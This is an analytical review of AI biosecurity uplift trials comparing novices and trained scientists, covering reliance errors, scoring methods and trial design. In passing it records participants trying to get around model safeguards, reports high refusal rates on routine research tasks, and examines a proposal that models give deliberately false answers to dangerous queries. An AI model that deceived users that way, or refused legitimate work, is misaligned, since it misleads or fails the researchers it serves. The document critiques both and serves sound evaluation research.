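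No group revised its plans without the model, so changes in the plans could also come from a second day of thinking or from boredom. The trial also graded whole plans and didn't track which suggestions people accepted, so it can't show whether a plan got worse because its writer adopted bad advice or misunderstood good advice.

Good output didn't reliably lead to better plans either. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they reviewed and 19% of the biological ones, but neither area showed material uplift. Novices may have failed to use some of this instruction, like the people who left a chatbot's correct suggestion out of their final answer. They may also have been able to find much of the same information with a search engine, in which case even perfect use of the model would have added little.

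## Do trained scientists gain more than novices in misuse trials?

Novices have more room to improve with AI than trained scientists, because they get more wrong without it. But scientists can ask better questions and discard more of the wrong answers, so they might still gain more. The trials so far can't show which effect is larger. The one trial that gave scientists and students the same tasks gave the two groups different versions of the model, and most of the others tested only one kind of participant.

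*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because even basic training may help them question it and judge its answers. The paper predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

Novices and scientists could also gain in different ways. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents make specialised biological AI tools easier for novices to use and help experts test far more designs.

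### Scientists and students with different models

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a trial with 50 biologists, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone answered five written questions about stages in creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

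On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the scientists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised the completeness of the scientists' answers by 0.82 points and the students' by 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

The scientists may have gained more because they had a better tool for the task, rather than because of their training. OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its safeguards, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the scientists'. The research version also gave longer lists and more figures, and cited sources more readily, though it made some of them up.

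The students could also have benefited from using language models more often. Around half of them used the models every day, while very few of the scientists did. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

The students weren't really novices. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the scientists. In a sample of the trial's conversations, the scientists asked more detailed questions than the students, which might be one reason for any larger gain.

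### RAND's three kinds of team

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran in the summer of 2023. Fifteen three-person teams each had seven weeks to write a plan for a fictional attack. Biology and security experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) on its biology and on its operations, and the researchers combined the two into a viability score.

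Twelve of the teams were "red cells", each meant to include a strategist, someone experienced in biology and someone experienced with language models. Four had only the internet and averaged 3.52. The other eight also had one of two language models and averaged 3.30. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers added three teams with narrower backgrounds to one of the four scenarios. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third team, a "black cell", was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. The table shows the viability scores for that scenario.

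| Team | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (mixed experience) | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson (operational experience) | no team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black (language-model experience) | no team | no team | 5.24 |

The crimson cells, whose members had no biology training, did badly, but all of them used a model. Without one, they might have scored even lower, or higher if the model had been misleading them. The exercise therefore doesn't measure how much they gained from using a model.

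The black cell, a team of three, had no biology training either, yet it wrote the highest-scoring plan of all 15. Its score isn't fully comparable, because the team finished late and the graders didn't formally discuss its plan. Those discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, but a deduction of that size would still leave the black cell well ahead of the other teams in its scenario. The team relied little on AI, and Mouton and colleagues attribute its score to careful reading of published research, not skill with the model. One team's result can't show much about similar people in general.

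Users' satisfaction with a model was a poor indicator of the quality of their plans. In another scenario, a red cell using model B said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of any red cell. The researchers suggest that teams with this model may have accepted inaccurate information without checking it, or may have lost time to checking. Either would lower a team's score, but losing time to checking is not overreliance.

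### PhD biologists in Anthropic's trials

The AI company Anthropic has tested how much people gain from using several generations of its models. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a trial on acquiring biological weapons. After this and other tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with only basic technical backgrounds, and released it with stronger safeguards.

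Participants in Anthropic's virology trials have more expertise, at PhD level. They write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders score it on a detailed rubric without anyone carrying it out. The rubric includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that participants using that model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for the older Sonnet 3.7. The table adds results from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 and its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The text of the April card gives no average score for Mythos Preview.

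| Model used | Days allowed | Average score, out of 1 | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | – | 4.3 |

The groups were small. Ten people used Opus 4.5, with eleven in its control group. Ten used Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview, and six people with only the internet were the control group for both. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but they also had one day less. The February card gives slightly different results for the Opus 4.5 trial, 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. Changes in the participants, the deadline or the grading can therefore affect the results as much as a new model.

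Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, but none wrote a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6, and ten of the twelve had at least four.

These trials show that scientists can gain a lot from AI on paper, even though they are better able than laypeople to spot its errors. The trials can't show whether scientists gain more than novices, because no novices did the task. The scientists also had no expertise in biological weapons or defence, so they are more like non-dermatologist physicians reading skin photographs than like dermatologists.

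### Did the scientists improve on the model?

The April card also reports an average of 4.0 critical failures for an "agentic" group. This group was five runs in which Mythos Preview wrote the protocol by itself, with additional tools. One sentence in the card describes the group as "assisted" by the model, which could wrongly suggest more human participants.

The model alone did about as well as PhD biologists using it. Its five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group. The scientists may have accepted most of what it wrote, including its errors. Or they may have corrected some errors and introduced about as many of their own, as experts in other fields do when they override good output. A count of the changes they made would distinguish these explanations, but nobody has published one.

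Even so, the scientists did better relative to the model than novices did on some written biology tests, where the models alone scored nearly twice as high as the novices using them. Scientists may make better use of a model's abilities than novices do. But the tasks and models differed, and a scientist could also have matched the model by copying its protocol.

In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity judged how useful Mythos Preview would be to someone planning an attack. Several independently concluded that it helps users most in the fields they know least about. One cautioned that this impression may arise partly because people miss errors outside their own field. For example, a virologist may find the model's advice patchy on virology but excellent on logistics, even if both are equally flawed.

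According to the April card, the specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans with the model. Ten PhD biologists without a background in weapons or defence used the model to attempt similar plans, and graders found critical shortcomings in every plan. In some cases, the model had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

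The contrast mostly reflects what the two groups knew beforehand, though it fits that view. Anthropic notes that specialists can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model, so the feasibility of their plans is weak evidence of what the model added. When asked directly what it added, the median specialist said it saved meaningful time. The specialists also rated their own plans, while outside experts graded the other group's.

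### Specialists and generalists with newer models

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a comparison of biologists with different specialities on a harmless task. Six teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

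Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic says this suggests that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places a fifth of the time by chance. Every team also used AI, so it is unclear how large the difference between generalists and specialists would have been without it.

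In Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams marginally outscored three generalist teams on the same task. Graders could not reliably tell which teams were specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing and avoiding small technical problems, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not pointed out.

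The two exercises suggest that AI can help a biologist work in a neighbouring field almost as well as a specialist. They provide much less evidence about novices, because every generalist had a PhD in biology. Each biologist also had a partner who knew how to get good answers from the model, which may have removed an advantage that specialists normally have.

Other results in the same cards suggest that experts gain more. In chemistry, Mythos 5 gave more help to users who knew more, although non-experts also did significantly better with it than with the internet alone. In a trial with five three-person teams that Anthropic describes as non-expert, participants reported moderate to high uplift in planning a biological attack, yet every plan had critical gaps. The RAND exercise illustrates why participants' own reports of uplift are weak evidence.

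Anthropic's scientific fellows tested Mythos 5.1 on similar planning tasks and found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. The September card also says that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, and that others carried those errors forward. This is the most direct statement in any of these trials that knowledgeable users are better at telling right output from wrong. But the card gives no counts, and users may learn to challenge a model from experience with AI as well as from training in biology.

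These judgements also come from few experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological (CB) evidence in that card, notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three of them rated the model's help with chemistry. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero. The review agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model's risk but criticises the lack of any third-party check.

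### Why ratios and points give different answers

Whether trained scientists or novices gained more depends on the measure. The table below compares the PhD biologists who used Opus 4.5 with the novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested on eight sets of biology tasks. The biologists' score without AI is calculated from their score with it and the ratio of 1.97.

| | Novices | PhD biologists |
|---|---|---|
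| Score without AI | about 5% | about 34% |
| Score with AI | about 17% | about 67% |
| Ratio | about 3.5 | about 2 |
| Gain in percentage points | about 12 | about 33 |
| Share of lost marks recovered | about 13% | about 50% |
| Odds ratio | about 4 | about 4 |

The novices gained more as a ratio, the biologists gained more in points, and the odds ratios are about equal. (The last of these treats the biologists' share of rubric marks as if it were a chance of success.)

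Ratios favour groups that start low. If a novice improved from 1% to 6% and a scientist from 50% to 55%, both would gain five points, but the novice's ratio would be 6 and the scientist's only 1.1. Someone who scores 5% can also improve twentyfold before reaching 100%, while someone who scores 34% can't triple their score. Gains in points have a different bias, because people near the top have little room to improve and people near the bottom may need several kinds of knowledge before they earn any marks.

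The two trials are still not comparable. The novices used several models and often got no credit for a partly correct answer, while the biologists used one model and earned marks for each part of a long protocol. A control group's score also depends on how much time it has and how much of the answer is already online. In Anthropic's trials, the internet-only group scored higher with four days than with two, so the company calculated each model's ratio from that trial's control group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing uplift estimates across studies that range from written tests to laboratory work.

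Misuse risk depends on how many people can complete the whole task, which neither a ratio of marks nor a gain in points measures. If each of the 18 critical failures in the virology trials were equally likely and independent of the others, about 0.03% of protocols would have no critical failures when the average was 6.6, and about 0.7% would when the average was 4.3. That is about a 27-fold increase, but less than one percentage point. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the true chances could be quite different.

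Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. On the same assumption, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 1.8. The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 is below the original threshold but far above the new one.

A small gain for a capable group can therefore matter more than a large relative gain for a group that still almost always fails. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about states and other well-resourced groups. They may gain less in relative terms because they can already do a lot, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they also have specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

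### No laboratory trial with scientists

All the trials with scientists described here tested written work, and the laboratory trials of uplift recruited novices. The September 2026 review cites only one randomized trial in its discussion of laboratory uplift, the eight-week one with 153 novices. It also mentions junior researchers who successfully edited genes with help from an AI system, but it describes no comparison group, so their success doesn't show how much the system helped.

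Scientists' training might make the most difference in a laboratory. A biologist might see that an experiment is failing days before a novice would, which could let scientists use advice that is only partly right. Their training could equally mean that they need little advice on routine work and gain only when a technique is new to them.

To compare how much scientists and novices gain from AI, researchers would need to give both groups the same tasks, and randomly assign half of each group to use the same model and half to work without AI. Choosing the tasks would be difficult. Scientists may nearly always succeed without AI at any task novices can sometimes do, and novices may fail, even with AI, at any task hard enough to leave scientists room to improve.

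Such a trial would also have to be large, because it would compare two gains, each of which is a difference between two groups. If results vary equally within all four groups, the trial would need about four times as many people as a two-group trial to estimate the difference between the gains as precisely as the two-group trial estimates one gain. To match even the limited precision of the eight-week trial, researchers would need about 600 participants, half of them trained scientists.

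## How should reliance change estimates of novice uplift?

A trial that compares novices with and without AI produces an uplift estimate that already reflects the mistakes they made in using it. Novices who followed wrong output or ignored right output scored lower as a result, so an analyst should not lower the estimate again for overreliance. A discount is appropriate only when someone predicts novices' performance from tests of the model alone.

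On the molecular biology test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. An analyst who knew only the models' score would have to cut it by about half to predict the novices' score. Halving the novices' measured score as well, to about 13%, would count the same errors twice, because that score already includes them.

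Some risk models start from AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests that a system usually takes without a human user. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, uses these scores to estimate the parameters of a risk model. If one of those parameters is a novice's chance of success, the estimate should be lowered.

A forecast of uplift may also include the effect of reliance errors. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, fitted to the results of past human trials. People in those trials made reliance errors, so the formula would already account for them. Its predictions would become less accurate if people got better at using AI.

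The right discount depends on the task. Novices using the models scored about half as high as the models alone on that test, 70% as high on LAB-Bench, and just as high on the human pathogen test. The British participants given medical scenarios scored little more than a third as high as the chatbots alone at identifying conditions. Even a discounted score overstates uplift, because novices would have got some of those answers right with only the internet.

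Adjusting a trial's result is legitimate if the people, model or task of interest differ from those in the trial, but the adjustment should cover only that difference. For example, if real users would check AI output more carefully than hourly-paid participants did, the uplift estimate should go up.

Estimating risk from uplift is a separate step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a future repeat of the eight-week laboratory trial found one, with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk isn't double counting, because someone who succeeds at laboratory tasks may not want to cause harm, or may fail at something else.

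### From one step to ten

In the first section's invented example, the novice was right 76.2% of the time and the expert 82.6% of the time when they used an AI that was right 80% of the time on its own. Suppose a project has ten steps like this and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, each person's chance of completing the project is their one-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

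Now suppose that people can notice a failed step and retry it once. If *A* is the chance of getting a step right and *n* is the share of failures the person notices, the chance of getting past a step becomes

*A* + (1 − *A*) × *n* × *A*

If novices notice 50% of their failures and experts notice 90%, this comes to 85.3% for novices and 95.5% for experts.

| | Novice | Expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
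| One step | 76.2% | 82.6% | 80% |
| Ten steps, no retries | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Ten steps, one retry after each noticed failure | 20% | 63% | – |

A six-point advantage on each step makes the expert about twice as likely as the novice to finish ten steps. With retries, the expert is about three times as likely to finish, mostly because the expert is better at noticing failures. If the expert and novice swapped their ability to notice failures, the novice would finish 46% of the time and the expert 34%, even though the expert would still be better at each step.

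The example multiplies the chances of success at each step, which probably underestimates how often whole projects succeed, because people who manage one difficult step are more likely to manage the next. But it also gives a second try the same chance as the first, which is probably too high because an AI may well repeat its mistake.

The laboratory trial gives a reason not to multiply gains from single tasks, as if the tasks were independent, into a large figure for a whole project. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If three independent tasks each had that gain, AI would make finishing all three about 2.9 times as likely. Their estimate for finishing the three core tasks was only 1.32 times (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The comparison is loose because the 1.42 describes a hypothetical new task, not those three.

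### Why silent errors matter more

An error the person notices wastes time and materials, but a silent one can ruin the project while they carry on. The novice in the example would finish 56% of the time if they noticed every failure and could retry once, compared with 7% if every failure were silent. Unlimited retries would raise the first figure to 100% but leave the second at 7%.

Retrying therefore helps people more when they are better at noticing failures. With unlimited retries at each step, the novice who notices half of all failures improves only from 20% to 23%, while the expert improves from 63% to 81%.

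A novice can also restart the project if the final result is visibly wrong. Five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time. But repeated attempts are rarely independent, because a novice who wrongly believes that a step went well will probably do it the same way next time.

How many errors go unnoticed depends on the setting as well as the person. In the eight-week trial, participants assembling DNA could send samples for sequencing every day and got the results within 24 hours. The results showed them whether something had gone wrong, though they still had to work out what. A novice working alone might not have such a quick check, and would then do worse than the trial suggests.

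### What should lower an estimate?

Real projects are often longer than trials. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. In the example with one retry per step, doubling the number of steps from ten to twenty would cut the novice's chance of finishing from 20% to 4% and the expert's from 63% to 40%. The expert would then be ten times as likely as the novice to finish, even though neither's skill at any step had changed.

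Misplaced confidence has a similar effect, because people who are sure that a step worked are less likely to check it. If confidence in the AI reduced the share of failures the novice noticed from half to a quarter, the chance of finishing ten steps would fall from 20% to 12%. This worry is realistic because, in the written biology trial, novices with AI were right less than half the time when they said they were certain.

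Neither point justifies lowering every trial's estimate, because trial participants also faced silent errors and were overconfident, and their scores already reflect that. An estimate should fall only to the extent that the real task is longer, gives less feedback or causes more overconfidence than the trial did.

### What should raise it?

Comparing answers from several models can help novices notice some errors they would otherwise miss. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their answers will differ in at least 80% of the cases where the first model is wrong. Those differences would give a novice who couldn't spot any of the mistakes unaided a reason to look again, though they wouldn't show which model is right. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement may then only make the novice more confident.

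Practice should help too. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected little uplift for people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. A short trial would miss that improvement. But people learn where AI fails only if they find out when it was wrong. The consultants who used ChatGPT for data science became worse at judging what it could do.

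Novices can also let an agent do whole steps for them. If a model does better alone than with a novice using it, handing over the step keeps the novice from rejecting good output. An agent may also check its own work and retry failed steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark in which every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert on computer-based biology tasks, including laboratory automation. When novices can delegate such steps, the model-alone score becomes a better guide to what they can achieve, though it remains a poor guide to steps they must do by hand.

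The most able novices matter more than the average novice. If nine in ten novices have a 1% chance of success and the rest have a 40% chance, the average is about 5%, but the able tenth account for more than four-fifths of the successes. A trial can miss even rarer people. If one novice in 200 could complete a task with AI, a group of 77, the size of the AI group in the laboratory trial, would have about a 68% chance of including no such person.

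People who attempt something harmful are also not a random sample of novices. They may be more determined than trial participants, or less capable than the students who often volunteer. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit real attackers and must use stand-ins with different motives. A group can also pool its members' skills, so it may be enough for one member to notice the AI's errors.

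### Why old results may understate novices more than experts

A better model makes fewer errors, so the ability to catch them, which is much of the expert's advantage, matters less. The table extends the ten-step example, with one retry after each noticed failure, to an AI that is right 95% of the time. Each person's habits stay the same.

| | Without AI | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
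|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | almost never | 20% | 53% |
| Expert | 31% | 63% | 80% |

With the weaker AI, the expert gains 32 percentage points and the novice 20. With the stronger one, the expert gains 49 and the novice 53. A trial that used the weaker AI would understate the gains from the stronger one by 17 points for the expert and 33 for the novice, and would wrongly suggest that the expert gains more.

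The errors a stronger AI still makes may be harder to notice. But a novice who noticed only a quarter of its failures would still finish about 40% of the time, twice as often as with the weaker AI.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, presents evidence that wrong output held novices back in the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed participants' conversations with the mid-2025 models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

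The trial's null result has two common explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. If so, more accurate text would help only a little. The other is that novices had bad instructions and couldn't tell. In that case, better models should help novices a good deal and trained biologists less, because the biologists would have rejected some of the bad instructions anyway. The new analysis supports the second explanation without ruling out the first. It also doesn't measure how novices perform with the newer models, which would take another trial.

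The argument applies best to work that experts already do fairly well. On a problem that is new to everyone, experts have plenty of room to improve, and a better model might help them more than it helps novices, who may not know what to ask for.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Researchers could directly test whether novices or experts gain more from a newer model by running the same comparison with both groups.

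### Would false answers stop novices better than refusals?

If novices are bad at spotting wrong output, a developer could use that to deter misuse. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the written biology trial, suggest that a plausible but false answer to a dangerous question may deter people more than a refusal. A user who is refused knows that a safeguard is at work and can look elsewhere, while a user who believes a false answer may spend time on something that won't work. Refusals did little in their trial, where 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

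Giving false answers instead of refusing might work especially well on novices, as the invented figures illustrate. Suppose the AI blocks one of the ten steps. If it refuses, the novice has to do that step alone and succeeds 30% of the time. If it gives a false answer, which the novice follows 70% of the time, the novice's chance of success is only 9%. The expert's chance falls from 70% to 49%. Compared with refusals, false answers would therefore reduce the novice's chance of finishing all ten steps by 70%, and the expert's by 30%.

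Zhang and colleagues report this as an observation, but their trial didn't randomly assign participants to receive refusals or false answers, so it doesn't establish which works better. Their participants also had several models to choose from, and most tried to verify what they were told. A user who asked a second model could discover the false answer unless every developer adopted the same policy, which would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download and modify.

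The policy would also require developers to deceive their users. They could hardly disclose this, because users who knew would check answers more carefully. Once people found out, they would have reason to doubt correct answers too, including safety advice. Training a model to deceive in one field might also make it less honest in others. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) studies how dishonesty can emerge from misaligned training samples, but it doesn't test this policy.

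Most seriously, the false answers would reach people with legitimate questions. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, tested 16 AI set-ups on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published work and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged across set-ups from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. If false answers replaced those refusals, many ordinary researchers would get wrong results without knowing it, and some hazardous requests would still get real help.

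Giving false answers would hurt legitimate users with little training most, for the same reason that it might work on malicious novices. A false answer could lead a student to waste months or cause an accident, whereas a refusal sends the student to a textbook or a supervisor.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a more honest alternative. The same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it, so only verified users would get answers that could be used for harm as well as good. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and verified people could misuse their access, but people without access would at least know that they hadn't received an answer. False answers don't seem worth the harm to everyone else, given how little evidence there is that they work better than refusals.

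### What should trials record?

To measure reliance directly in a trial, researchers would need to record each participant's answer before and after seeing AI output, along with a confidence rating, for every decision. The trial that Gupta and colleagues report comes close to this, because one group wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it.

Committing to a first answer may itself change how people use the AI. To test this, researchers could ask for a first answer on a random half of the questions, let people use the AI as they normally do on the other half, and compare the final answers.

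Researchers also need to know whether each piece of output a participant received was correct. A model's average score isn't enough, because participants ask different questions and get different replies. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs of these conversations. But in a personal post published by METR, one of the laboratory trial's researchers names finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as one challenge for future trials. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows that this can be done after a trial has ended.

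Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include people without AI, people with AI and the AI alone, all on the same tasks. Researchers can use the AI-alone results to measure how much performance is lost between the model and its user and, with the logs, to find where it is lost. Suppose a model scores 80% when researchers give it the full question, its replies to participants are right 60% of the time, and participants' final answers are right 45% of the time. Participants lost 20 points in getting good output, which better prompting would address. They lost another 15 in using that output, which better judgement about when to follow the AI would address.

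Trials also need to test experts on the same tasks, to show whether the second loss is specific to novices. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that studies comparing AI with humans need more rigorous and transparent human baselines. If the experts had less time or different tools than the novices, their scores are weak evidence of how expertise changes reliance.

Trials of longer projects should also record which failures people notice, how long they take to notice them and whether they recover. In the ten-step example, noticing and recovering from failures matters more than accuracy at each step, but a final success rate doesn't measure it separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring recovery from failure separately from planning and physical work, and reporting uplift separately for each level of user expertise.

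The AI can change during a trial. In the last few weeks of the eight-week laboratory trial, participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. Researchers should use fixed versions where they can, and otherwise record which version produced each reply.

Researchers have to make most of these decisions before the trial starts, because they can't later recover a first answer that participants never gave. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, organises its advice by stage, from design to documentation, and includes suggestions for uplift studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, acknowledges that its current version doesn't cover everything that uplift studies may need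 to report.

Researchers should also say whether a trial is meant to estimate how well users do with AI now or how well they would do after a few years of getting used to it. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' research complained that people often confuse the two. A trial with typical novices estimates current performance. Estimating later performance calls for participants with more practice, better tools and time to learn from failure, and for repeated trials as models improve.

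The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly easy. Adding experts is harder because they are difficult to recruit.
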